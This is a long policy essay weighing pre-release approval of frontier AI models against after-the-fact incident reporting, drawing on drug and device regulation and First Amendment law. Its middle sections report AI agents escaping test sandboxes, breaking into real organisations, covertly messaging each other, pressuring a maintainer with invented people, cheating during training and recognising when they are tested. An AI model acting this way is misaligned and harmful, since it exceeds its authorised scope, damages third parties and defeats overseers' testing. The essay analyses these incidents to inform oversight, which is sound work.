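The American arrangement gives developers less assurance than the word "approval" suggests. A drug company with FDA approval can normally rely on it until the agency finds grounds for withdrawal. Anthropic spent time and effort letting the government test its safeguards before launch and still lost the product three days later.

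Neither company objected to government review itself. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and later sections cover bills that would create one. In June it objected to the standard for recalling a model. The company believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, the government could recall every model on the market. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. This could give officials a threshold for acting, although the companies writing the scale would also be subject to it.

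OpenAI accepted the limited launch as a "short-term step" but did not want it to become the default, because it kept the model from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected more bluntly, telling O'Brien, "No law. No process. No oversight."

### The unpublished framework

The 2 June order was supposed to replace this improvisation with a repeatable procedure. But in mid-July, CNBC reported that the government would start deciding which partners could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. The report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on anonymous sources, and the White House again replied that it does not approve releases. The order already provided for choosing partners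 jointly, so the dispute may be over who makes the final decision.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with invited companies at the White House three days later. They did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

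The framework exempts open-source and open-weight models, as three people familiar with it confirmed to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Nobody can recall these models after release, so on grounds of reversibility there is a stronger case for reviewing them beforehand than for reviewing closed models. The exemption is easier to defend if open models remain well behind the best closed ones, but CNBC reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in July with its open-weight Kimi K3. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered Moonshot anyway, though it could have covered American developers of open models.

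OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, having slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes it as the company's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and that paying customers were to get it within days. OpenAI was therefore still using a staged launch two months after the GPT-5.6 episode, this time for a model it had placed in its own highest risk category.

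The secrecy drew objections from the left and the right. On 9 September, 28 groups, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could entrench the leading companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left these laboratories out of its briefings. Semafor reported a related concern in the industry that companies that haven't seen the framework may decline to join because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

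For now the disadvantage is probably smaller than the letter suggests. Open models are exempt, and few small laboratories can train anything powerful enough to qualify. A company approaching the frontier for the first time is the most likely to suffer, because it would have to plan a launch without knowing how long the review would take or what might cause its model to fail. Investors and customers would face the same uncertainty.

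There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published questions would help developers train their models to pass, and detailed results could show attackers which weaknesses to look for. The coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts. But these reasons don't apply to the names of the deciding officials, the deadlines or the procedure for contesting a result, and even China's internet regulator uses published pass marks.

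## What each system lets a regulator know in time to act

Evidence about a model usually improves with time, but regulators have fewer options left for acting on it. American officials had specific evidence against Fable 5 only after its release. Their worry about GPT-5.6 was vaguer, but it came early enough for a short delay to address it.

Arnold and Llerena write of incident reports that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." A report about a hosted model can lead its developer to switch it off. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, the same report can only help warn possible victims and influence what happens to the next model.

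### Rules in advance or payment afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when a society should set safety rules in advance and when it can rely on making people pay for the harm they cause. His four conditions for choosing between them carry over fairly well to after-the-fact notification, which differs from liability but under which the authorities also respond only once something has happened.

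The first condition is who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product better than any regulator will choose more sensible precautions than a regulator would, provided it expects to pay for accidents. AI developers know more about their models than governments do, which counts against prior approval, but reporting duties and government testing can narrow the gap.

Shavell's second condition is whether the company could pay for the worst harm it might cause. If it couldn't, that favours setting rules in advance. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $50 million and has too little reason to be careful.

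The third condition, the chance that nobody sues, does too. Victims may not know who harmed them, or that anyone did. Both happened in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system before the company knew whose system it was. Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

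The last condition is administrative cost. Courts deal only with accidents, whereas a regulator has to check everybody, including the large majority who would have done no harm. This was a problem in merger control, where about 90% of reported deals went through without an initial investigation. It matters less for frontier AI because there are few developers.

Shavell concluded that the two approaches often work best together. For catastrophic AI risks, the second and third conditions seem most important, since a court can't collect $100 billion from a company that doesn't have it. But these conditions only support having some rule in advance, and a rule that developers must secure their weights would satisfy Shavell's argument as well as a rule that they must ask permission.

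### Waiting when a mistake can't be undone

A more direct argument for holding a model back comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or leave it alone for now. Their argument requires that development can't be reversed, that its costs and benefits are uncertain, and that waiting will bring information that could change the decision. If all three hold, developing now has an easily overlooked drawback, because it gives up the chance to use what one would have learned by waiting. This is true even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

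Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing has an 80% chance of bringing society $10 billion in benefits and a 20% chance of doing $30 billion in damage, so publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 billion on average. If the developer waited a year, it would learn which case is true, but the benefits would fall from $10 billion to $7 billion. It would then publish only if the model was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 = $5.6 billion on average.

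Now suppose the developer offers the model through an API and can withdraw it after $5 billion of damage. Releasing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = $7 billion, so waiting is no longer the better choice. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, which differ only in whether the developer can withdraw it.

Each of the three premises can be disputed when the argument is applied to AI. Some releases that look reversible are only partly so, because switching off an API doesn't restore a hospital's stolen records. The uncertainty premise is the easiest to defend, though people who think the chance of catastrophe is negligible will see little reason to wait.

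The premise about information is the weakest. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that people can sometimes learn about a development only by going ahead with it, and the argument can then favour acting sooner. The American delay in approving thalidomide, for instance, was useful because evidence arrived from countries that had not waited. An AI authority that delays a model should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn during the delay.

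Delay can also do permanent damage. If a model would help hospitals find flaws in their software, some hospitals will suffer attacks during the delay that they could have prevented with it.

### An illustrative model

A small calculation can show when review before release is worth adding to a duty to report afterwards. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous and H the harm it would then do. A report after release can avert a share r of that harm, so the expected harm with a reporting duty alone is pH(1 − r). Adding a prior review that catches a dangerous model with probability q reduces the expected harm by pHq(1 − r).

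The review costs D in delay for every model. It also wrongly blocks a share f of the safe ones, and each time society loses the benefit B. Review therefore pays when

pHq(1 − r) > D + (1 − p)fB

If p = 1%, H = $100 billion, q = 0.5, D = $100 million, f = 5% and B = $2 billion, the right side is $100 million for delay plus $99 million for false blocks, or $199 million. The left side depends heavily on r.

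| Share of harm a later report can avert (r) | Benefit of adding review | Cost of adding review | Share of dangerous models review must catch to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $199 million | 20% |
| 0.2 | $400 million | $199 million | 25% |
| 0.6 | $200 million | $199 million | 50% |
| 0.8 | $100 million | $199 million | 99.5% |

The value of prior review falls as after-the-fact reports become more effective, from twice its cost when r is 0.2 to half its cost when r is 0.8. Even a mediocre review is worthwhile if reports come too late to help, but an almost perfect review barely breaks even if reports work well.

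It is easy to overestimate r, because someone has to notice the problem, someone has to report it, and someone with the power to act has to do so quickly. If each step works 80% of the time, r can't be higher than about 0.51, and in this example the review is worthwhile. Where the authority that receives the report has no power to order a stop, as in California, r depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to do.

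The result is also sensitive to p, the number people disagree about most. With r at 0.2, review is worthwhile if more than about one model in 200 is dangerous. With r at 0.8, the threshold rises to about one in 50. Many experts would put the risk below the first figure or above the second, and the formula can't be used to settle that dispute.

It also assumes that a blocked model does no harm, but if a competitor releases an equally dangerous one a few months later, the review has only delayed the harm. And r covers only the harm from the model in question, although a good report may also prevent the next accident. Both simplifications make review look better than it is relative to reporting.

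**Released weights.** For a model that anyone can download, r is close to zero apart from what potential victims can do to protect themselves. The case for review before release is therefore strongest here. Reviewers may also have better evidence, because similar closed models tend to come first. A British government analysis reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* found that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. An authority could spend those months studying how people misuse the closed model. But the short lag also reduces the benefit of blocking any one open model, since another may soon follow from a country the authority can't reach.

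**Hosted models.** A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see how people use it and cut off their access, so r may be high for slow harms such as a long-running fraud. It is much lower for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Statutory deadlines of days or weeks hardly matter in that case, and stopping the attack depends mostly on the developer's own monitoring.

**Internal use.** Review at release cannot catch a model that is never released, so q is zero. A rule about the dangerous activity itself could help, such as one requiring notice and a short wait before a hazardous test. Without such a rule, whether the regulator finds out in time depends entirely on r and on whether the company notices what its models are doing.

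### What evidence exists at each stage

Before training, an authority can know how much compute a developer plans to use, what data it has, how it will protect the weights, and how capable similar models have been, but not what the new model will be able to do. Even expert forecasts go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that rate too. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times and the second nearly six times, so an authority that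 licensed a training run based on the November forecast would have prepared for a less capable model than the one it got.

Training produces more evidence than most proposals take into account. In its report on the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI describes models learning to cheat during training. One model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating of this general kind had become more common as training went on, though most of it was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites.

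A developer can also pause a training run partway through. OpenAI reported that it paused a large run in the summer of 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart. A regulator with access at that stage could have checked whether the new requirements were adequate, which is a more concrete question than whether a future model will be safe.

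Once a model exists, people can test it. GPT-6 Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest cyber risk level, so the company tested the model's safeguards more heavily before release. A review before release is supposed to produce this kind of information, and here it came early enough for OpenAI to act on it.

Some facts about a model come out only once people use it. Millions of users will try things that a few dozen testers did not, and other companies will connect the model to software its developer has never seen. The jailbreak in Fable 5 was found only once the model was in use, even though two governments had helped test its safeguards.

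### How much a test before release can show

AISI's December 2026 results show that a good test can reveal a lot about a model but may leave a regulator little time to act. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

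The institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and finished on 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, is dated 17 November, so AISI had four days between its last test and the launch. It published its results on 1 December, two weeks after the model came out. The published result for GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, came about three months after that model went on sale.

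It is not clear that AISI should have blocked the model, even if it had been able to. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the product customers get. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test showed that the model is extremely capable, but to decide on release, a regulator would also need to know how hard it is to get past the safeguards, which requires a different test.

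The institute's chief executive said it had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. Such unexpectedly fast progress is a problem for any approval rule with a fixed pass mark. A rule against releasing models that could solve Zero Energy would have blocked no models in July, but from September it would have blocked every new flagship OpenAI model.

Results also depend on how much testers spend. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In the December figures, GPT-6 Astra's median time to break in was 42.6 hours, so testers who gave up after a day would have recorded most of its runs as failures. The newer model had a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs, so a thorough test needs time but not necessarily a large budget.

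Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass a safety review and then behave differently with customers. Adding more tests of the same kind would not easily rule this out.

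Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and at first suspected that it was. It then decided otherwise, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. Good behaviour in a test may reflect a model's beliefs about whether its environment is real, and those beliefs can be wrong in either direction.

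Two tests of the same model can suggest opposite conclusions about its safety. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The tests measured different things, so both results may be correct, but an authority that had approved the model based on the first test would have had a misleading picture of it.

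Testing before release can still be useful. In the illustrative model, a review that catches only a quarter of dangerous models is worthwhile if later reports can prevent little of the harm. But the evidence suggests that an authority should give a pass less weight than a failure, and should keep testing after it grants approval.

### What drug regulators learn after approval

Drug approval has far better tests than AI does, and it still misses many safety problems. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs for a median of nearly 12 years. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a significant safety problem, meaning that the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or the FDA added its most serious type of warning or issued a public safety message. The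 first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

Only three of the 123 such events were withdrawals. For nearly all of the drugs, the FDA changed the advice and left the product on sale. Many of the problems were probably too rare to show up in trials of a few thousand people. Problems were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval and among those the FDA approved close to its deadline. The link with deadlines is only a correlation, but it is relevant to proposals that would give an AI regulator a fixed number of days to decide.

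The FDA's experience also shows that reports can't be relied on to catch what approval misses. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects that occurred with those reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94% went unreported. For specific serious reactions, the median was 85%.

Underreporting matters less when a harm affects many people or is unusual. If a drug causes a rare condition in 1,000 people and doctors report 60 cases, the authority may well notice. It will probably miss an increase in heart attacks, because doctors see heart attacks every day. AI incidents raise the same difficulty, because a break-in by an AI agent can look much like one by a human.

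Most of the reporting systems in the review relied on busy doctors, who had little to gain from filling in a form. Under AI laws, a handful of companies must report or face fines, so their reporting rate ought to be higher. But an AI developer has to report its own failure, while a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting somebody else's product.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from several laboratories got into other organisations' computer systems, or tried to. All the cases happened during testing, and none involved a member of the public using a commercial product.

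| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Three organisations | GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and some of its users |
| When it happened | 11–13 July (main intrusion) | From April | 25–28 July |
| When the tester realised | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
| When it told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | Before publishing |
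| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July | By 5 August |

The testers told the public within about a week of understanding what had happened, but in some cases they took much longer to reach that understanding. OpenAI realised what had happened a week after the intrusion ended, and Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months.

Hugging Face found the attack on its systems by itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm about one of its tests. The companies connected the test to the attack on 20 July, when they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

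The first account OpenAI published left out much of what outside experts wanted to know. The company promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. When the report came out in late August, it showed that staff had seen warning signs from late May, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the findings, and OpenAI's own timeline is detailed enough to test what a reporting rule could have achieved:

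- On 26 May agents in training used a software flaw to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent going online without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research systems. Staff traced it to a cyber test and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the service that supplied them with software packages. They took it offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and restarted cyber tests on 7 July.
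- On 8 July agents got back onto the internet. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

If the law had required OpenAI to report the takeover it found on 5 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July and the European Code's five-day deadline on 10 July, the day before the intrusion began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. But a prompt report would have helped only if someone had read it at once and had the power to stop the tests, which California's emergency office does not have. The report might also not have caused alarm. According to OpenAI, the managers in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were leaving each other messages.

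A rule that covered the May incident would have produced a report by about 10 June, a month before the hack, even with a 15-day deadline. The trigger for a report therefore matters more in this case than the deadline. New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline but kept its definition of a reportable incident, although changing the definition would have been more useful.

Prior approval at release would not have prevented the hack either. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was going through government review at the time. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 started on 26 June, the day agents in OpenAI's tests first took over the package service. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, two days before Axios reported that officials had agreed to a broad launch. Any reviewer could easily ask for recent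 security incidents as well as test scores, and one who did so here could have learned about the takeover in time.

Anthropic started looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents by the following day. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, recognised that the company was real and continued. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site's security systems removed it about an hour later.

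Anthropic had the records of these break-ins all along. This exposes a gap in reporting laws. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would close much of the gap. Anthropic got results quickly, which suggests that these searches would not be very expensive, at least for a large developer.

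The third case is awkward for supporters of government testing because AISI was the tester. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

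The institute shut the tests down within an hour of the first alarm, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. A law that requires more testing before release will also create more opportunities for such accidents, so testers need containment rules as much as developers do.

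These were the incidents organisations chose to disclose. According to Mission Local, the hijacking of a German website in May became public only months later, through Reuters. Voluntary disclosure can therefore have gaps even when a company is under intense scrutiny.

The disclosures, which no state law had required, came too late for Hugging Face, but they led companies and governments to act. OpenAI shut down the models involved and later stopped training the main one. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had published, and AISI began checking its past tests for similar behaviour. In September, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state followed in November with what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading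 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

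## What is chilled: development, release and candour

A rule chills an activity when people give up something lawful and useful because of it. For example, a company might drop a harmless model that translates medical records because it can't afford the review or can't predict the result. A company that releases a model two months late has suffered a delay, and one that spends $5 million on extra paperwork has paid a compliance cost, but neither has given up the model. If a company abandons a model because it would help people build weapons, the rule has worked as intended.

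Chilled projects are hard to count because they never reach the market, so economists instead study what happens to new products when a government tightens or relaxes its rules. The best evidence comes from drugs and medical devices.

### New drugs after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the 1962 law that required American drug companies to prove a new drug was effective and get permission before selling it. In his data, companies introduced about 42 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

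*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes how Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then forecast how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the new law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. The law doesn't seem to have kept out mostly ineffective drugs, since expert ratings suggested that both before and after the change, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective.

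The weakness of Peltzman's model is that it included only demand. Companies may have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and better toxicology was making tests more expensive anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

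Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963, but didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. For the years after 1960, their basic equation for the United States was:

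log(N/E) = a − 0.85D − 0.15T

N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending about five years earlier, and T is the number of years since 1960. D is 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards, to capture the effect of the new law. 0.15 is the British rate of decline, which stands in for everything other than regulation. Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the equation implies that the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by about that much. Other versions gave figures as low as 1.8. These estimates are deliberately cautious, because some of the British decline probably came from regulation too.

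This is fairly good evidence that strict approval can double the cost of innovation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of requiring permission alone, because the 1962 law also required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over trials. An AI rule that required only evidence of safety, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would probably avoid much of the testing cost. But the FDA's average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, and many AI models would be out of date after a wait that long.

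Some of the releases lost in the United States moved abroad. After 1962, companies introduced a growing share of American drug discoveries in Britain first, or only there. The companies still developed these drugs, but American patients got them later or not at all.

### Medical devices: going first and getting lighter rules

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first companies to seek approval for new kinds of medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than those that followed. She estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

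According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the extra wait arose largely because the FDA was unsure how to judge the evidence and companies were unsure what to submit. The novelty of the technology had little to do with it. After the agency published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants got through review about 40% faster.

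The same confusion seems likely with the first AI model to have a dangerous new ability, since the developer and the authority won't have an agreed test for it. Stern's results also strengthen the case against keeping the American review framework secret. However, her study compares companies that all needed approval, so it can't show how many devices were never built. Earlier studies of drugs found that going first brought regulatory advantages, so approval systems don't always penalize pioneers.

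Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to measuring what approval suppresses. The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence, Class II devices usually need a lighter review that compares them with existing products, and makers of Class I devices mostly just register their facilities. Rogers studied what happened when the agency moved established device types to a lower class, comparing them with similar types it didn't move.

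| Outcome | Strict to moderate review (Class III to II) | Moderate review to almost none (Class II to I) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | More than doubled | Up about 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | Up about 600% in FDA filings | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No statistically clear change, but possibly more hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

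The 600% rise started from a base of only one new company every ten years per type of device, so it was smaller than it sounds. Only 12 types moved from Class III to Class II. Still, patents rose gradually and stayed high for years, which suggests that companies were doing new research, not just releasing finished products.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries mainly to lawsuits. Companies with Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, and they lost that defence when the devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which could afford to pay damages. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that no longer had this protection, safety didn't improve.

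Rogers's study gives an AI regulator a good reason to relax approval as a type of model becomes familiar, but little reason to start without it. Rogers studied mature, relatively low-risk products, and estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops being harmful to safety only after it has been on the market for about 30 years, and that a move to Class I takes 63 years. Frontier models are often a few months old. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a company could never pay for the catastrophe it might cause.

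Strict testing can also be justified. Researchers explain on an LSE blog that the FDA required large randomised trials for cardiac stents, which hold open blocked arteries, while European authorities often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial. Their study, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found that American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and that Europe could gain from more testing. The FDA may therefore have been about right on stents but too strict about established devices such as soft contact lenses.

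### Does approval protect the largest companies?

A common objection to licensing is that big companies can afford it and small ones can't. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) supports a licensing system but warns that excessively complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. A $20 million review would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

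The device studies support this worry. After the move from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Stern found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Such companies may avoid going first for other reasons, but a longer and less predictable review probably discourages them too.

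Supporters reply, plausibly, that a compute threshold limits the burden to a few rich developers. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips at half their peak speed takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A company that can pay for this can also pay for a review costing a few million dollars. But a survey that Rogers cites put the average cost of taking a medical device through full FDA approval at $75 million. An AI review that expensive would raise the cost of the training run by two-thirds.

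Delay hurts newcomers more than fees do. An established company can keep selling last year's model while it waits for approval, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Lawmakers can exempt companies with low revenue, as the American state laws do with their heavier duties, but a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it earns much.

Approval could also help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them. A hospital that has never heard of a small AI company might buy its model if a competent agency had approved it. This works only if the agency can tell good models from bad ones, and today's AI tests may not be good enough for that.

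### AI releases that rules have delayed

The clearest examples of regulation delaying AI products come from European privacy law. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. According to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), privacy rules have slowed the introduction of large language models in Europe more generally. These rules govern the use of personal data, so the delays are weak evidence about the effects of a duty to report a dangerous model.

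There is much less evidence about safety review. The American government's request over GPT-5.6 delayed the model's general release by up to 13 days, though OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased launch. The delay was not a chilling effect in the strict sense, because OpenAI did release the model.

Companies also delay models when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company feared criminals would misuse the model or the model would hack into systems without permission. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the safeguards weren't ready by January.

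Those six weeks should not count as a delay caused by regulation. A legal requirement of 30 days' notice need not have added to them, because Anthropic could have given notice at the start of the delay. The decision is also imperfect evidence of what companies would do if left alone, because Amodei was calling for legislation and, according to Johnson, wanted the pause to push other companies to support a wider halt.

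Companies' explanations for withholding a product call for similar caution, because blaming a regulator can help their lobbying. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that Europe's newer device rules reduce innovation rested largely on self-reports until 2026, when researchers published an economic model of the effect. AI policy doesn't yet have an equivalent of Rogers's comparison between products that faced a rule and similar ones that didn't.

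### Is a licence to publish a model a prior restraint?

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish a model could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which are government orders or licensing rules that block speech in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

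The closest precedents for AI involve encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

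Supporters of licensing can answer that model weights differ from source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. Nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks. Courts have also allowed some restrictions on what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

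The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether model weights are speech. The constitutional objection looks weakest against requiring a licence to train a model, which resembles a safety rule for dangerous equipment. It is strongest against requiring a licence to publish weights, but open weights are also where review before release would be most useful.

Even a system that restricts speech can be lawful if it has strong enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law that left cinema owners to bring their own appeals, with no guarantee of a quick decision. The Court set out what a lawful system would need:

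- The censor must, within a short and definite time, either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The censor must prove that the film falls outside the law's protection.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court has been more lenient with permit rules that don't depend on what people want to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it didn't require the *Freedman* procedure for permits to hold large events in a park, though officials still needed clear standards and applicants needed access to the courts. A government could argue that a test for hacking ability likewise doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Opponents would respond that a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon is part of its content.

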